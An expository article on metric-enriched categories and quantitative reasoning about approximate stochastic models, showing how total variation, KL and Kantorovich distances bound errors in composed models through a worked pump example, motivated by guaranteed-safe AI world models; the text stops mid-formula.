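# Metric-enriched categories and quantitative equational reasoning about approximate models

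## Stochastic maps, composed models and the question of error

A metric-enriched category is a system of composable maps with a distance between any two maps of the same type, in which the error in a composite is at most the sum of the errors in its parts. Quantitative equational reasoning is a method of proof for such systems. It replaces equations s = t with statements of the form "s and t are at distance at most ε", and has rules for deriving new statements from old ones. Together they let a modeller reason about a large model whose parts are only approximately right.

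Much of the current interest comes from AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of designs with three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which sets out the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which supplies a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the model. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, describes "categorical and diagrammatic foundations" as the programme's bet for modelling systems that mix software, physics and chance. The target applications include power grids, supply chains and medical devices. Engineers have to build a model of that size from smaller ones, some estimated from data and others deliberately simplified, so each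 carries some error.

### A pump with three states

A pump can be OK, degraded or failed, and its state after one time step depends partly on its current state and partly on chance. This can be described by a stochastic map, also called a Markov kernel, which assigns to each input a probability distribution over outputs. When the sets of inputs and outputs are finite, the map is a stochastic matrix, which has one column for each input, no negative entries, and columns that each sum to one. This is the convention in Perrone's *Markov Categories and Entropy* (2022), but many textbooks put the distributions in rows.

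The running example uses two maps for the pump. The reference map P is the best description available, and the modeller puts the simplified map Q into the larger model.

| Next state | P from OK | P from degraded | P from failed | Q from OK | Q from degraded | Q from failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Degraded | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Failed | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.06 | 1 |

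Under both maps, a failed pump stays failed and a degraded pump recovers with probability 0.1. Each entry of Q is within 0.01 of the matching entry of P.

### Putting maps together

To look two steps ahead, run P and feed its output into P again. In general, a map f from X to Y followed by a map g from Y to Z gives a map from X to Z, and the rule is to sum over the middle variable:

(g∘f)(z | x) = Σ_y g(z | y) f(y | x).

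This is matrix multiplication. An OK pump can fail within two steps only by first degrading, so P gives a failure probability of 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 and Q gives 0.03 × 0.06 = 0.0018. The full two-step distributions from OK are (0.9624, 0.0366, 0.0010) under P and (0.9439, 0.0543, 0.0018) under Q. The formula assumes that, given the middle state, the second step is independent of the first. A pump that wears out with age violates this assumption unless the state includes age.

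A string diagram depicts such a composite. Boxes stand for stochastic maps, and wires stand for what passes between them. From left to right, the diagram of the two-step prediction has a wire entering a box marked P, a wire from that box to a second box marked P, and a wire leaving the second box.

Parallel composition combines two processes that run side by side without affecting each other. Its diagram has one box above another, with no wire between them. The probabilities multiply: (f⊗h)(y, b | x, a) = f(y | x) h(b | a). If two independent pumps both start OK and each has probability 0.02 of being degraded one step later, the probability that both are degraded is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004.

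The copy map takes a state x to the pair (x, x) with certainty, and is drawn as a wire that splits in two at a dot. Its position in a diagram matters once there is randomness. If one pump runs for a step and two displays then show its state, the diagram is P followed by a copy, and starting from OK both displays read "degraded" with probability 0.02. If the copy comes before P instead, the initial state goes to two separate boxes, each with its own randomness, and the probability of two "degraded" results drops to 0.0004. *Quantitative Monoidal Algebra* (Lobbia, Różowski and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with a die, where duplicating the outcome of one roll differs from rolling twice. A modeller who draws the second diagram for a plant whose two pumps share one power supply will badly underestimate the chance of losing both.

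Discarding is drawn as a wire that ends in a dot. Its matrix is a single row of ones, so it sums the probabilities over the discarded output. Discarding one output of either two-output diagram above leaves the same distribution, (0.98, 0.02, 0). The two diagrams differ only in how their outputs are correlated, so checking each output separately would not reveal the difference.

### Categories, Markov categories and metrics

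A category consists of objects, morphisms from one object to another, a way to compose two morphisms when the first ends at the object where the second starts, and an identity morphism on each object that changes nothing when composed with another morphism. Composition is associative, so brackets do not matter. Finite sets and stochastic matrices form a category, usually written FinStoch. The set {OK, degraded, failed} is one of its objects, and P and Q are morphisms from that object to itself.

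A Markov category adds the rest of what the pump diagrams used. The name and the now standard definition come from Fritz (2019), in *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels, conditional independence*, which builds on earlier work by Golubtsov and by Cho and Jacobs. *A categorical account of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm* (2026) sets the definition at the end of a chain of increasingly specific structures. A symmetric monoidal category is a category with parallel composition and the freedom to cross wires. A copy-discard category also has a copy map and a discard map on every object, and these obey the rules one would expect:

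- copying and then discarding one of the copies is the same as doing nothing;
- making a third copy from either of two copies gives the same result;
- swapping the two copies has no effect.

A Markov category also requires that running any morphism and then discarding its output be the same as discarding its input. For a matrix, this is the condition that each column sums to one.

These axioms are attractive because they don't use matrices or integrals. As Fritz shows, they hold for finite sets, for Gaussian noise, for general measurable spaces and even for maps that list possible outcomes without giving them probabilities, so a theorem proved from the axioms holds in all these settings. The axioms also guarantee that two diagrams with the same wiring denote the same map, wherever the boxes sit on the page, so one can rearrange boxes as steps in a proof.

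A metric on a set assigns each pair of elements a distance d(a, b) ≥ 0 that is zero exactly when a = b, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c). A function f between two sets with metrics is nonexpansive if d(f(a), f(b)) ≤ d(a, b) for all a and b, so its outputs are never further apart than its inputs. For example, halving real numbers is nonexpansive under the usual distance |a − b|, but doubling them is not.

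### Why equality is too strict

Classical reasoning with diagrams proves that two composites are equal, but composites of estimated parts almost never are. Suppose P is exactly right, and an engineer estimates its first column from 1,000 recorded steps of pumps that began OK. The expected number that degrade is 20, with a standard deviation of about 4.4, and the chance of observing exactly 20 is about 9%. Sampling variation alone therefore makes the estimate miss the true 0.02 roughly nine times in ten. A test for equality would then reject the estimate, just as it would reject a model in which failed pumps repair themselves overnight.

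Deliberate simplification has the same consequence. A more abstract model can make a safety specification easier to state and verify, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, but it loses some accuracy, so it can be expected to agree only approximately with the more detailed model.

In cryptography, too, exactness is impossible in principle. With probability 2^−σ, a process that checks a guess against a random key of σ bits gives a different answer from a process that always answers "wrong". The distance between the two processes is therefore never zero, but it shrinks towards zero as σ grows. *Parametric Iteration in Resource Theories* (Di Giorgio, Sobocinski and Voorneveld, 2025) uses metric-enriched categories to capture this sense of security.

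The useful question is therefore how far apart two maps are, but answering it requires a reference to measure from. The true dynamics of a pump, let alone of a power grid, may be unattainable, so Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, suggest measuring each model against the most accurate reference model available. If there is separate evidence that the reference lies within some ε of reality, that ε is added to the total error.

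### The question

If each part of a model is within a known error of the part it stands for, how large can the whole model's error be, and is knowing this enough to certify safety?

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a simple answer in a footnote. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy provably satisfies its specification in the model for n steps, then the policy should satisfy it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.01, the size of the discrepancy between P and Q, the guarantee is about 90% for ten steps and about 37% for a hundred. The guarantee is sound, but over a hundred steps it is nearly useless for safety-critical applications.

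The scale of the probabilities matters even over short runs, because an error of 0.01 is small relative to 0.98 but very large relative to 0.001. Suppose a regulator requires that an OK pump fail within two steps with probability at most 0.0015. P meets the requirement and Q does not, although their corresponding entries differ by at most 0.01. If Q were the truth and P the model, a regulator relying on the model would approve an unsafe pump.

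A measure of a model's error also depends on which inputs it covers. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned models used for planning and control, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety. Errors accumulate over imagined trajectories, and a planner that searches for good outcomes tends to favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. A model that is accurate on average can therefore be least accurate on the inputs the planner chooses. This is a strong reason to define the distance between two maps by the input on which they differ most.

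The question also depends on the component models' errors being known. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to research in which agents learn world models with measurable abstraction error, so this assumption has some basis. But a bound on the composed model's error is only as reliable as the error estimates for its components.

### Two ways for errors to pile up

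A diagram can contain several inexact parts. The two-step pump model contains Q twice where the reference contains P twice, so it has two component errors of 0.01 each. The two-step distributions from OK differ by at most 0.0185 in the probability of any event, which is less than the sum of the component errors. More generally, Perrone states that if a measure of discrepancy satisfies one inequality for sequential composition and one for parallel composition, then the discrepancy between two diagrams with the same wiring is at most the sum of the discrepancies between their boxes.

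Alternatively, a modeller may simplify one model repeatedly. Suppose someone rounds the entries of Q to the nearest 0.05 to get a third map, R. From OK, the probability of degrading goes from 0.02 in P to 0.03 in Q to 0.05 in R, so the errors of 0.01 and 0.02 add up to 0.03. From degraded, rounding turns Q's column (0.10, 0.84, 0.06) into (0.10, 0.85, 0.05), which is P's column, so the errors cancel. The triangle inequality holds in both cases, since it requires only that the total error be no larger than the sum of the separate errors.

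Not every sensible measure of discrepancy controls both kinds of accumulation. Rischel and Weichwald give a counterexample that uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Their reference model has two air conditioners that affect the temperature of a room, each with settings from 1 to 100. One simplification removes the influence of the second air conditioner, and a further one removes the influence of the first as well. With both air conditioners set to 100, the divergence is 0.22 for the first simplification and 0.39 for the next. The sum is 0.61, but the divergence from the reference model to the final one is 1.52. The reference model gives a temperature above 1 in 39% of cases, and the final model does so in about 1%. (The paper prints the last figure as 0.01%, but its own definitions give roughly 1.2%.) Rischel and Weichwald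 also show that for any ε, however small, and any K, however large, they can construct a case where each simplification introduces a divergence of at most ε but the two together introduce a divergence of more than K.

The same divergence can still handle several inexact parts in one diagram because, as Perrone proves, it satisfies both composition inequalities. However, it does not satisfy the triangle inequality. The Kantorovich distance, which measures how far probability has to move, does satisfy the triangle inequality, but composition can enlarge it unless one restricts which maps are allowed. The total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, satisfies the triangle inequality, and composition does not enlarge it even without such a restriction.

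## Total variation distance and why composition does not increase it

For distributions φ and ψ on a finite set X, the total variation distance is the largest gap in the probability of any event:

tv(φ, ψ) = max |φ(A) − ψ(A)|, taken over all events A ⊆ X.

From an OK pump, P leads to the distribution (0.98, 0.02, 0) and Q leads to (0.97, 0.03, 0). The largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event is 0.01, so their total variation distance is 0.01. In general, the distance ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no possible outcome in common.

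### Other ways to calculate it

A set with n elements has 2^n events, which is too many to check one by one. Fortunately, the largest gap always occurs at the event that contains exactly the outcomes more likely under φ than under ψ, since adding or removing any other outcome can only narrow it. Both distributions sum to one, so whatever φ has in excess on this event, it lacks on the rest of X. The sum of all the absolute differences therefore counts the gap twice, and

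tv(φ, ψ) = ½ Σ_x |φ(x) − ψ(x)|.

For the OK pump this is ½ (0.01 + 0.01 + 0) = 0.01.

A coupling of φ and ψ is a joint distribution for a pair of variables, the first with distribution φ and the second with distribution ψ. The total variation distance is also the least probability, over all couplings, that the two variables differ. For any event A, the variables differ whenever the first lies in A and the second does not. This has probability at least φ(A) − ψ(A), so no coupling can make the probability of differing smaller than the total variation distance. A coupling reaches this minimum if both variables take each value x together with probability min(φ(x), ψ(x)) and the remaining probability goes to pairs that differ. For the OK pump, simulations of P and Q coupled this way both end in OK with probability 0.97 and both end in degraded with probability 0.02. In the remaining 0.01, the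 pump is OK under P and degraded under Q. Two independent simulations would differ with probability 0.0488.

Perrone also expresses total variation as the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, over all functions with values between 0 and 1. The distance therefore applies to costs as well as events. If the next step's repair bill depends only on the pump's next state and is always between £0 and £5,000, the expected bills under P and Q differ by at most 0.01 × £5,000 = £50.

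To compare two stochastic maps f and f′ from X to Y, take the worst input:

d(f, f′) = max_x tv(f(x), f′(x)),

where f(x) is the output distribution for input x. For matrices, this is the largest distance between matching columns. The columns of P and Q are 0.01 apart for an OK pump, 0.01 apart for a degraded one and identical for a failed one, so d(P, Q) = 0.01.

Taking the maximum makes this a strict standard. Suppose a model matches P exactly for OK and degraded pumps but has every failed pump repair itself overnight. Its distance from P is 1, the largest possible, no matter how rarely pumps fail.

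### Metric-enriched categories

A metric-enriched category is a category with a metric on each collection of morphisms that share a source and a target, such that

d(g∘f, g′∘f′) ≤ d(f, f′) + d(g, g′)

for all f, f′ from X to Y and all g, g′ from Y to Z. When the category also has parallel composition, the usual definition adds a matching condition:

d(f⊗h, f′⊗h′) ≤ d(f, f′) + d(h, h′).

An enriched category generalises an ordinary category by replacing the set of morphisms from one object to another with something else, such as a number or a metric space, and giving a rule for combining these replacements. Lawvere (1973) showed in *Metric spaces, generalized logic, and closed categories* that a metric space is itself an enriched category. Its objects are points, and the number d(a, b) replaces the set of morphisms from a to b. These numbers combine by addition, so the composition law becomes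 the triangle inequality, d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c), and the identity morphisms become the condition d(a, a) = 0.

In a metric-enriched category, the maps from X to Y form a metric space instead of just a set. The objects here are sets of states. Composition must respect the metrics, which is what the inequality for g∘f requires.

Kubiś (2018), in *Metric-enriched categories and approximate Fraissé limits*, traces the concept to Eilenberg and Steenrod. The paper states the condition in two parts: composing two maps with the same map, before or after, must not increase the distance between them. Setting g = g′ or f = f′ in the sum inequality gives the two parts, and together with the triangle inequality they imply the sum inequality. Kubiś also points out that every category becomes metric-enriched if distinct morphisms are at distance 1. Exact reasoning about diagrams is thus the special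 case in which every error is 0 or 1.

### Errors in sequence

Stochastic maps between finite sets form a metric-enriched category under total variation. If f′ and g′ approximate the maps f and g, the error in their composite is at most the sum of the two separate errors. We can prove this by replacing f with f′ first, and then g with g′.

Suppose first that we replace f with f′ and keep g. For any input x and event C among the final outcomes, the probability of C is the average of h(y) = g(C | y), where y has distribution f(x) before the replacement and f′(x) after it. The values of h lie between 0 and 1, so the two averages differ by at most tv(f(x), f′(x)). Hence d(g∘f, g∘f′) ≤ d(f, f′). Passing two distributions through the same map can reduce the distance between them but cannot increase it. Information theorists call a result of this kind a data processing inequality.

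Next, we keep f′ and replace g with g′. On input x, g∘f′ and g′∘f′ average the distributions g(y) and g′(y), respectively, with the same weights f′(y | x). The distance between these averages is at most the weighted average of the distances tv(g(y), g′(y)). *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) derives this property, known as convexity, from the half-sum formula. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so d(g∘f′, g′∘f′) ≤ d(g, g′). By the triangle inequality, the total change is at most d(f, f′) + d(g, g′).

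For the two-step pump model, starting from OK, the replacements look like this:

| Two-step model | OK | Degraded | Failed | Distance from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, then P | 0.9624 | 0.0366 | 0.0010 | |
| Q, then P | 0.9536 | 0.0449 | 0.0015 | 0.0088 |
| Q, then Q | 0.9439 | 0.0543 | 0.0018 | 0.0097 |

Replacing the first P moves a probability of 0.01 from OK to degraded after one step. Some of this difference disappears because an OK pump and a degraded pump can be in the same state one step later. Under P their next-state distributions are 0.88 apart, so 0.01 × 0.88 = 0.0088 remains. Replacing the second P adds slightly less than 0.01 because the errors of Q's columns partly cancel in the average. The total error is 0.0185, below the bound of 0.02. A pump that starts degraded has a two-step error of 0.0179, so 0.0185 is the worst case.

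The bound is therefore close to the true error here, but it applies to every event, so it can be very loose for a rare one. An OK pump fails within two steps with probability 0.001 under P and 0.0018 under Q. A modeller who knows only the figure for P and that the total error is at most 0.02 can conclude that the probability under Q is at most 0.021, which is 14 times the regulator's limit of 0.0015.

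### Why the larger error is not enough

If the error of a composite were at most the larger of the two component errors, a long chain of equally good parts would be as good as one part. Some distances do behave this way. According to nLab, an online reference work on category theory, replacing the sum of two numbers with the larger of them in Lawvere's construction gives an ultrametric space, where d(a, c) is at most the larger of d(a, b) and d(b, c).

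Total variation does not allow it. Let f produce 0 with certainty, and let f′ be a fair coin with outcomes 0 and 1. Let g be the identity on {0, 1}, and let g′ move 0 to 1 with probability 1/2 and leave 1 alone. Then f and f′ are 1/2 apart, and so are g and g′. The composite g∘f always gives 0. The composite g′∘f′ gives 0 only if the coin lands on 0 and g′ then leaves it there, which has probability 1/4. The composites are 3/4 apart, more than either component error. (Lobbia and colleagues make the same point with a different pair of matrices, but the matrices they print give a distance of 1/4, which does not show it.)

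The sum of the component errors in this example is 1, so the bound leaves some room. Couplings account for it. Suppose the component errors are a and b, and simulate both composites together, with the best coupling at each stage. After the first stage, the simulations agree with probability at least 1 − a. If they agree, they receive the same input at the second stage, and they agree again with probability at least 1 − b. The error of the composite is therefore at most

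1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) = a + b − ab.

Lobbia and colleagues use a coupling to prove the sum inequality. Keeping a factor of 1 − a that they round up to 1 gives this sharper version. With a = b = 1/2 it gives exactly 3/4, so no better general bound in terms of a and b is possible. With a = b = 0.01 it gives 0.0199 instead of 0.02. For small errors the difference hardly matters, and the sum is easier to work with.

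### Errors in parallel

For parallel composition, we can also replace one component at a time. We first compare f⊗h with f′⊗h, where h runs independently alongside. We couple the outputs of f and f′ so that they differ as rarely as possible, and use a single simulated output of h for both systems. The two systems then differ only when the outputs of f and f′ differ, so running h alongside does not increase the distance. For the same reason, replacing h with h′ adds at most d(h, h′). By the triangle inequality, the distance between f⊗h and f′⊗h′ is at most d(f, f′) + d(h, h′).

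For two independent pumps that both start OK, the probability that both are still OK after one step is 0.98² = 0.9604 in the reference model and 0.97² = 0.9409 in the simplified model. The models differ most on this event, so the total variation distance is 0.0195. No other starting state gives a larger distance, so the maximum is again just under the bound of 0.02.

Some papers give a stronger rule for parallel composition, in which the error is only the larger of the two component errors, because they mean something else by "parallel". In the category that Lobbia and colleagues study, the input to the combined system selects one of the two maps, and only that map runs. A plant simulator, for example, might take either a pump state or a valve state and apply the matching model. Each input is subject to only one map's error, so the maximum is correct. Di Giorgio and colleagues call this composition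 disjunctive, in contrast to their own conjunctive composition, where both maps run. Applying the disjunctive rule to two pumps that run side by side would give an error of at most 0.01, about half the true figure.

### Errors along a diagram and along a chain

Total variation is one of many ways to measure how far apart two distributions are, and some of the others are more convenient for statistics. Perrone asks which of them work with diagrams, starting from a very general definition. A divergence on a set assigns to each pair of elements x and y a number D(x ‖ y) between 0 and infinity, with D(x ‖ x) = 0. It need not be symmetric or satisfy the triangle inequality. (Lawvere had already argued that the usual definition of a metric was too restrictive, and dropped symmetry but kept the triangle inequality.) A divergence on a Markov category assigns a divergence to each collection of maps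 with the same source and target, so that the sequential and parallel inequalities both hold.

Perrone calls the sequential inequality "horizontal", because it runs along a diagram from left to right, and the triangle inequality "vertical", because it runs along a chain of replacements for the same box. These correspond to the two ways errors accumulate described in the previous section. A measure can satisfy either inequality without the other. The proof for total variation used the triangle inequality to derive the sequential one, so a divergence that doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality needs a different proof of the sequential inequality.

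The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the main example. For distributions p and q,

D(p ‖ q) = Σ_x p(x) ln(p(x) / q(x)).

The proof of its horizontal inequality uses the chain rule. By this rule, the KL divergence between two joint distributions of a pair (x, y) is the divergence between the distributions of x plus the average divergence between the distributions of y given x. The average is at most its largest term, and discarding x afterwards cannot increase the divergence. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library*, a 2025 paper on probability theory in the proof checker Lean, reports machine-checked proofs of the chain rule and of the data processing inequality for f-divergences, a large family that includes KL.

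From OK, the KL divergence from P to Q is 0.00194, and from degraded it is smaller. The horizontal inequality therefore bounds the two-step divergence by 0.00388, and the true value is 0.00365. In the previous section's chain of replacements, rounding Q gives a map R that sends an OK pump to degraded with probability 0.05. The divergence from Q to R, also from OK, is 0.00488. These two divergences sum to 0.0068, but the divergence from P to R is 0.0121, so the vertical inequality fails, as it did for Rischel and Weichwald's air conditioners. Under total variation, the errors along this chain add up exactly.

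KL divergence also differs from total variation in how it treats possible outcomes that a model rules out. Suppose a simplified model leaves out the transition from degraded to failed and moves its probability of 0.05 to "still degraded". The total variation error is 0.05, but the KL divergence from the reference to the model is infinite because the model gives probability zero to something that can happen. An infinite value is useful if the missing transition is dangerous, but a single harmless omission can also make the bound useless.

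The Tsallis divergences are a family of measures that do not work with diagrams in general. For order 2, the definition reduces to

T(p ‖ q) = Σ_x p(x)² / q(x) − 1.

Perrone gives a counterexample with two-element sets. The input distributions are (1/2, 1/2) and (3/4, 1/4), which are 1/3 apart by this measure. The two maps applied to them are 16/19 apart at the input where they differ most. The sum is about 1.175, but the divergence between the outputs is about 1.250.

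The horizontal inequality fails because the sums Σ p²/q multiply for independent pairs, so component errors a and b combine to (1 + a)(1 + b) − 1 = a + b + ab, which is more than a + b. Taking a logarithm turns the product into a sum. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of Σ p²/q, or ln(1 + T), and it does satisfy the inequality. In the counterexample, the component errors become 0.288 and 0.611, which add up to 0.899, more than the output divergence of 0.811.

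| Measure | Horizontal: errors of boxes in a diagram at most add | Vertical: errors of successive replacements at most add |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Yes | Yes |
| Kullback–Leibler | Yes | No |
| Rényi | Yes | Not in general |
| Tsallis | Not in general | Not in general |

Classifying all the measures that satisfy the sequential and parallel inequalities is still an open problem, according to Perrone. Of the measures in this table, total variation is the safe choice for an engineer who will both assemble a model from parts and simplify it in stages.

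### Keeping the intermediate states

So far the comparison has covered only the final state. A safety specification may instead concern the whole run, for example that the pump never leaves OK. Perrone proves a characterisation that covers this case. When the distance between maps is the worst case over inputs, the sequential and parallel inequalities together are equivalent to two simpler conditions:

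- discarding part of an output never increases the divergence;
- if a map f follows a distribution p and the intermediate value is kept, the divergence between the resulting joint distributions is at most the divergence between p and p′ plus the worst-case divergence between f and f′.

The second condition also gives a bound on histories. Starting from OK, the pump stays OK for both steps with probability 0.9604 under P and 0.9409 under Q. The distance between the distributions of two-step histories is 0.0195, slightly more than the 0.0185 for the final state alone, because some pumps degrade and recover, which the final state does not show. The bound of 0.02 applies to both distances.

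The characterisation also gives a practical test for a new measure of error. It is enough to check what happens when one forgets a variable and when one adds one, rather than checking every way to compose maps.

### Copying an output and reusing a box

In a diagram, an inexact box can affect several places in two different ways, and they have very different costs.

Suppose one pump runs for a step and ten displays then show its state. The diagram has one inexact box, followed by exact copying. Post-processing cannot increase the distance, so the joint error of the ten displays is at most 0.01. It is also at least 0.01, because discarding nine of the displays leaves the original output. Copying therefore adds nothing to the total variation distance, even though an error in the pump's state appears on every display.

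Keeping further records can also leave the distance unchanged. *A Mathematical Framework for Causally Structured Dilations* (Houghton-Larsen, 2021) proves that, for classical channels, copies of the input and output suffice to generate any other by-product the process could leave behind. If both pump models use the same rule to produce a maintenance log from the states before and after the step, the log adds nothing to the distance between them.

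Suppose that ten independent pumps each run for a step, and the modeller uses Q for all of them. The diagram has ten inexact boxes, each with its own randomness, so the bound is 10 × 0.01 = 0.10, even though only one matrix was estimated. If all ten start OK, the probability that none degrades is 0.817 under P and 0.737 under Q, and the total variation distance is 0.080. This is eight times the error for ten displays of one pump. In general, k uses of a box with error ε add at most kε to the total error. Di Giorgio and colleagues prove a result of this form for a repeated process by replacing one step at a time, with each replacement adding one error to the total.

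The count only makes sense if the two diagrams have the same wiring. Otherwise, small component errors don't guarantee that the diagrams are close. For example, one diagram can again be a single pump with two displays, and the other can be two independent pumps that start in the same state. If both diagrams use P itself, every component error is zero. But from a degraded start, the two displays always agree, while the two independent pumps end up in different states with probability 0.265. This probability is also the distance between the diagrams, and it is more than 26 times the error of replacing P with Q.

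## Kantorovich distance and the Lipschitz condition

Suppose one model predicts that the water level in a tank is exactly 2.000 m and another predicts exactly 2.001 m. The event "the level is 2.000 m" has probability 1 under the first model and 0 under the second, so their total variation distance is 1. The distance would also be 1 if the second model had predicted an empty tank. Total variation does not depend on how far apart two different outcomes are, so it is a poor measure of error for levels, pressures, costs and other quantities with a natural scale.

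The Kantorovich distance, also called the 1-Wasserstein distance, starts from a metric d on the outcomes. For distributions φ and ψ on a set X,

W(φ, ψ) = min E[d(x, y)],

where the minimum runs over all couplings of φ and ψ, with x distributed as φ and y as ψ. A coupling now works as a transport plan. It specifies how much probability to move from each outcome to each other outcome, and the cost is the amount moved times the distance. If one of the distributions is a single point, there is only one possible plan, so the cost is the average distance from that point, as Fritz and Perrone (2017), in *A Probability Monad as the Colimit of Spaces of Finite Samples*, show. The two tank predictions are therefore 0.001 m apart. (On an unbounded scale, the average distance from a fixed point has to be finite, or the distribution is infinitely far from every point prediction.)

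If all mistakes are equally bad, so that any two distinct outcomes are at distance 1, then E[d(x, y)] is the probability that x and y differ, and W is the total variation distance.

### The pump states on a line

The pump's states lie on a line, with OK at 0, degraded at 1 and failed at 2. From OK, the reference map P gives (0.98, 0.02, 0), the simplified model Q gives (0.97, 0.03, 0), and a third model, also simplified, gives (0.97, 0.02, 0.01). Both simplified models are at total variation distance 0.01 from P. Under the Kantorovich distance, Q is still 0.01 away, but the third model is 0.02 away because it moves a probability of 0.01 from OK to failed, a distance of 2.

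To be sure of the figure 0.02, we need to know that no cheaper plan exists. Let f be any nonexpansive function from the states to the real numbers. For every coupling,

E[f(y)] − E[f(x)] = E[f(y) − f(x)] ≤ E[d(x, y)],

so the gap between the averages of f is a lower bound on the cost of every plan. Take f to be the position itself. Its average is 0.02 under P and 0.04 under the third model, so every plan costs at least 0.02, and the plan above costs exactly that. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality theorem states that the two sides always meet: W(φ, ψ) is the largest gap between the averages of a nonexpansive function under φ and ψ.

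In *Case Studies in Generalized Kantorovich-Rubinstein Duality*, Wild, Schröder and colleagues (2025) explain the function as a list of prices for a commodity in different places. If the function is nonexpansive, nobody can profit by buying in one place, paying the full transport cost and selling in another. The gap between the average prices is then the most that a trader could offer a logistics firm for all the transport.

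The dual form turns a distance between models into a bound on the difference between their expected costs. If the repair bill changes by at most £2,000 for each unit of position, the expected bills under P and the third model differ by at most 0.02 × £2,000 = £40. The dual form doesn't give this kind of bound for the probability of an event on a continuous scale, because the event's indicator function jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary. Bounding that probability requires a safety margin around the event.

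### Composition can stretch distances

The distance between two stochastic maps is again the largest distance between their output distributions over all inputs. Applying a further map after both never increases this distance under total variation, but it can under the Kantorovich distance. Rischel and Weichwald give a deterministic counterexample. Let X contain the points 1 and 2, at distance 1, and let Y contain the same points at distance 2. One model predicts 1 and the other predicts 2, so the models are at distance 1 in X. Applying the identity map from X to Y after both models leaves their predictions unchanged but increases the distance to 2. A change of units between two components has the same effect.

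The problem also occurs without a change of units, as the pump example shows. From a degraded start, Q gives failed 0.01 more probability than P does, and degraded 0.01 less, so the two distributions are 0.01 apart. After both take one more step under P, they are 0.0105 apart. The distance grows because a degraded pump has a 10% chance of recovering and a failed pump has none.

The Lipschitz constant of a stochastic map g is the smallest number L such that

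W(g(y), g(y′)) ≤ L d(y, y′) for all inputs y and y′.

Under P, OK and degraded lead to distributions 0.93 apart, and degraded and failed lead to distributions 1.05 apart. P therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1.05 and is not nonexpansive.

The constant depends on where the modeller puts the states. If the "failed" state moves from position 2 to position 3, perhaps because replacing a pump costs more than the modeller first assumed, then P has a constant of exactly 1, but the largest distance between P and Q doubles from 0.01 to 0.02. Rischel and Weichwald count this dependence as a reason to avoid such distances. They argue that a modeller must already know how much each variable matters and what the model is for to choose a metric. Their objection is stronger for newly invented abstract variables than for a pump whose repair costs are on file.

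Some maps have no finite Lipschitz constant. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever the level in the tank exceeds 2 m, and "alarm" and "no alarm" are at distance 1. Two levels on either side of the threshold produce outputs at distance 1 however close the levels are, so the ratio of output distance to input distance has no upper limit. Sensor noise can make the constant finite. If the sensor's reading is off by a random amount, uniformly distributed within 5 cm either way, then raising the level by 1 mm changes the probability of an alarm by at most 0.01, which gives a constant of 10 per metre.

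### The repaired bound

Let f′ and g′ approximate f and g, and let L be the Lipschitz constant of g. Then

d(g∘f, g′∘f′) ≤ L d(f, f′) + d(g, g′).

The proof again replaces one map at a time, starting with f. For a given input, draw y and y′ from the best coupling of the two intermediate distributions, then draw z and z′ from the best coupling of g(y) and g(y′). Given y and y′, the average distance between z and z′ is at most L d(y, y′). Averaging over y and y′ gives at most L d(f, f′). Since this procedure couples the two final distributions, the Kantorovich distance between them is also at most L d(f, f′). Replacing g with g′ adds at most d(g, g′), as it did under total variation.

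Replacing g before f gives the same bound, but with the Lipschitz constant of g′ instead of that of g. This helps when the reference system is only partly known, because the modeller can still calculate the constants of the model's own maps. For two steps of the pump, with the failed state back at position 2, the constant of P is 1.05, which gives a bound of 1.05 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.0205. The constant of Q is 1.04, which gives 0.0204. The true worst case is 0.0199, which occurs when the pump starts in the degraded state.

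For n steps with the same error ε and the same constant L, the error made at the first step passes through n − 1 later maps, the error at the second step passes through n − 2, and so on. The total is at most

ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1)).

With ε = 0.01 and ten steps, this gives:

| Lipschitz constant | Factor applied to the first step's error | Bound on the total error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.065 |
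| 1 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 1.1 | 2.36 | 0.159 |

No smaller bound holds in general. If the reference map multiplies a number by L, and the model multiplies it by L and then adds ε, the errors add up to exactly this bound.

The constant also affects which components most need a better estimate. With L = 1.1, the first five steps contribute 0.098 of the 0.159 total, so improving the early components helps more. With L = 0.9, those steps contribute only 0.024 of 0.065, so the late components matter more.

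### Copying and independence pull in opposite directions

A map with two outputs needs a metric on pairs. Candidates include the sum metric, which adds the distances in the two coordinates, and the maximum metric, which takes the larger of them.

Under the sum metric, copying doubles distances, because the copy map sends x and x′ to (x, x) and (x′, x′), which are 2d(x, x′) apart. Sending the pump's state to ten displays therefore multiplies the error by ten, whereas under total variation it leaves the error unchanged. Counting the error once per copy can be appropriate. For example, if an operator pays a repair bill and a penalty for lost output, and both depend on the pump's state, then an error in the state affects the total cost twice.

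Under the maximum metric, copying leaves distances unchanged, but running two independent processes side by side can stretch them. Let f take a number t between 0 and 1 and return 1 with probability t and 0 otherwise. This map is nonexpansive, since f(t) and f(t′) are exactly |t − t′| apart. Run it twice, independently, on the inputs (0, 0) and (ε, ε), which are ε apart. From (0, 0), the output is always (0, 0). From (ε, ε), at least one output is 1 with probability

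1 − (1 − ε)² = 2ε − ε²,

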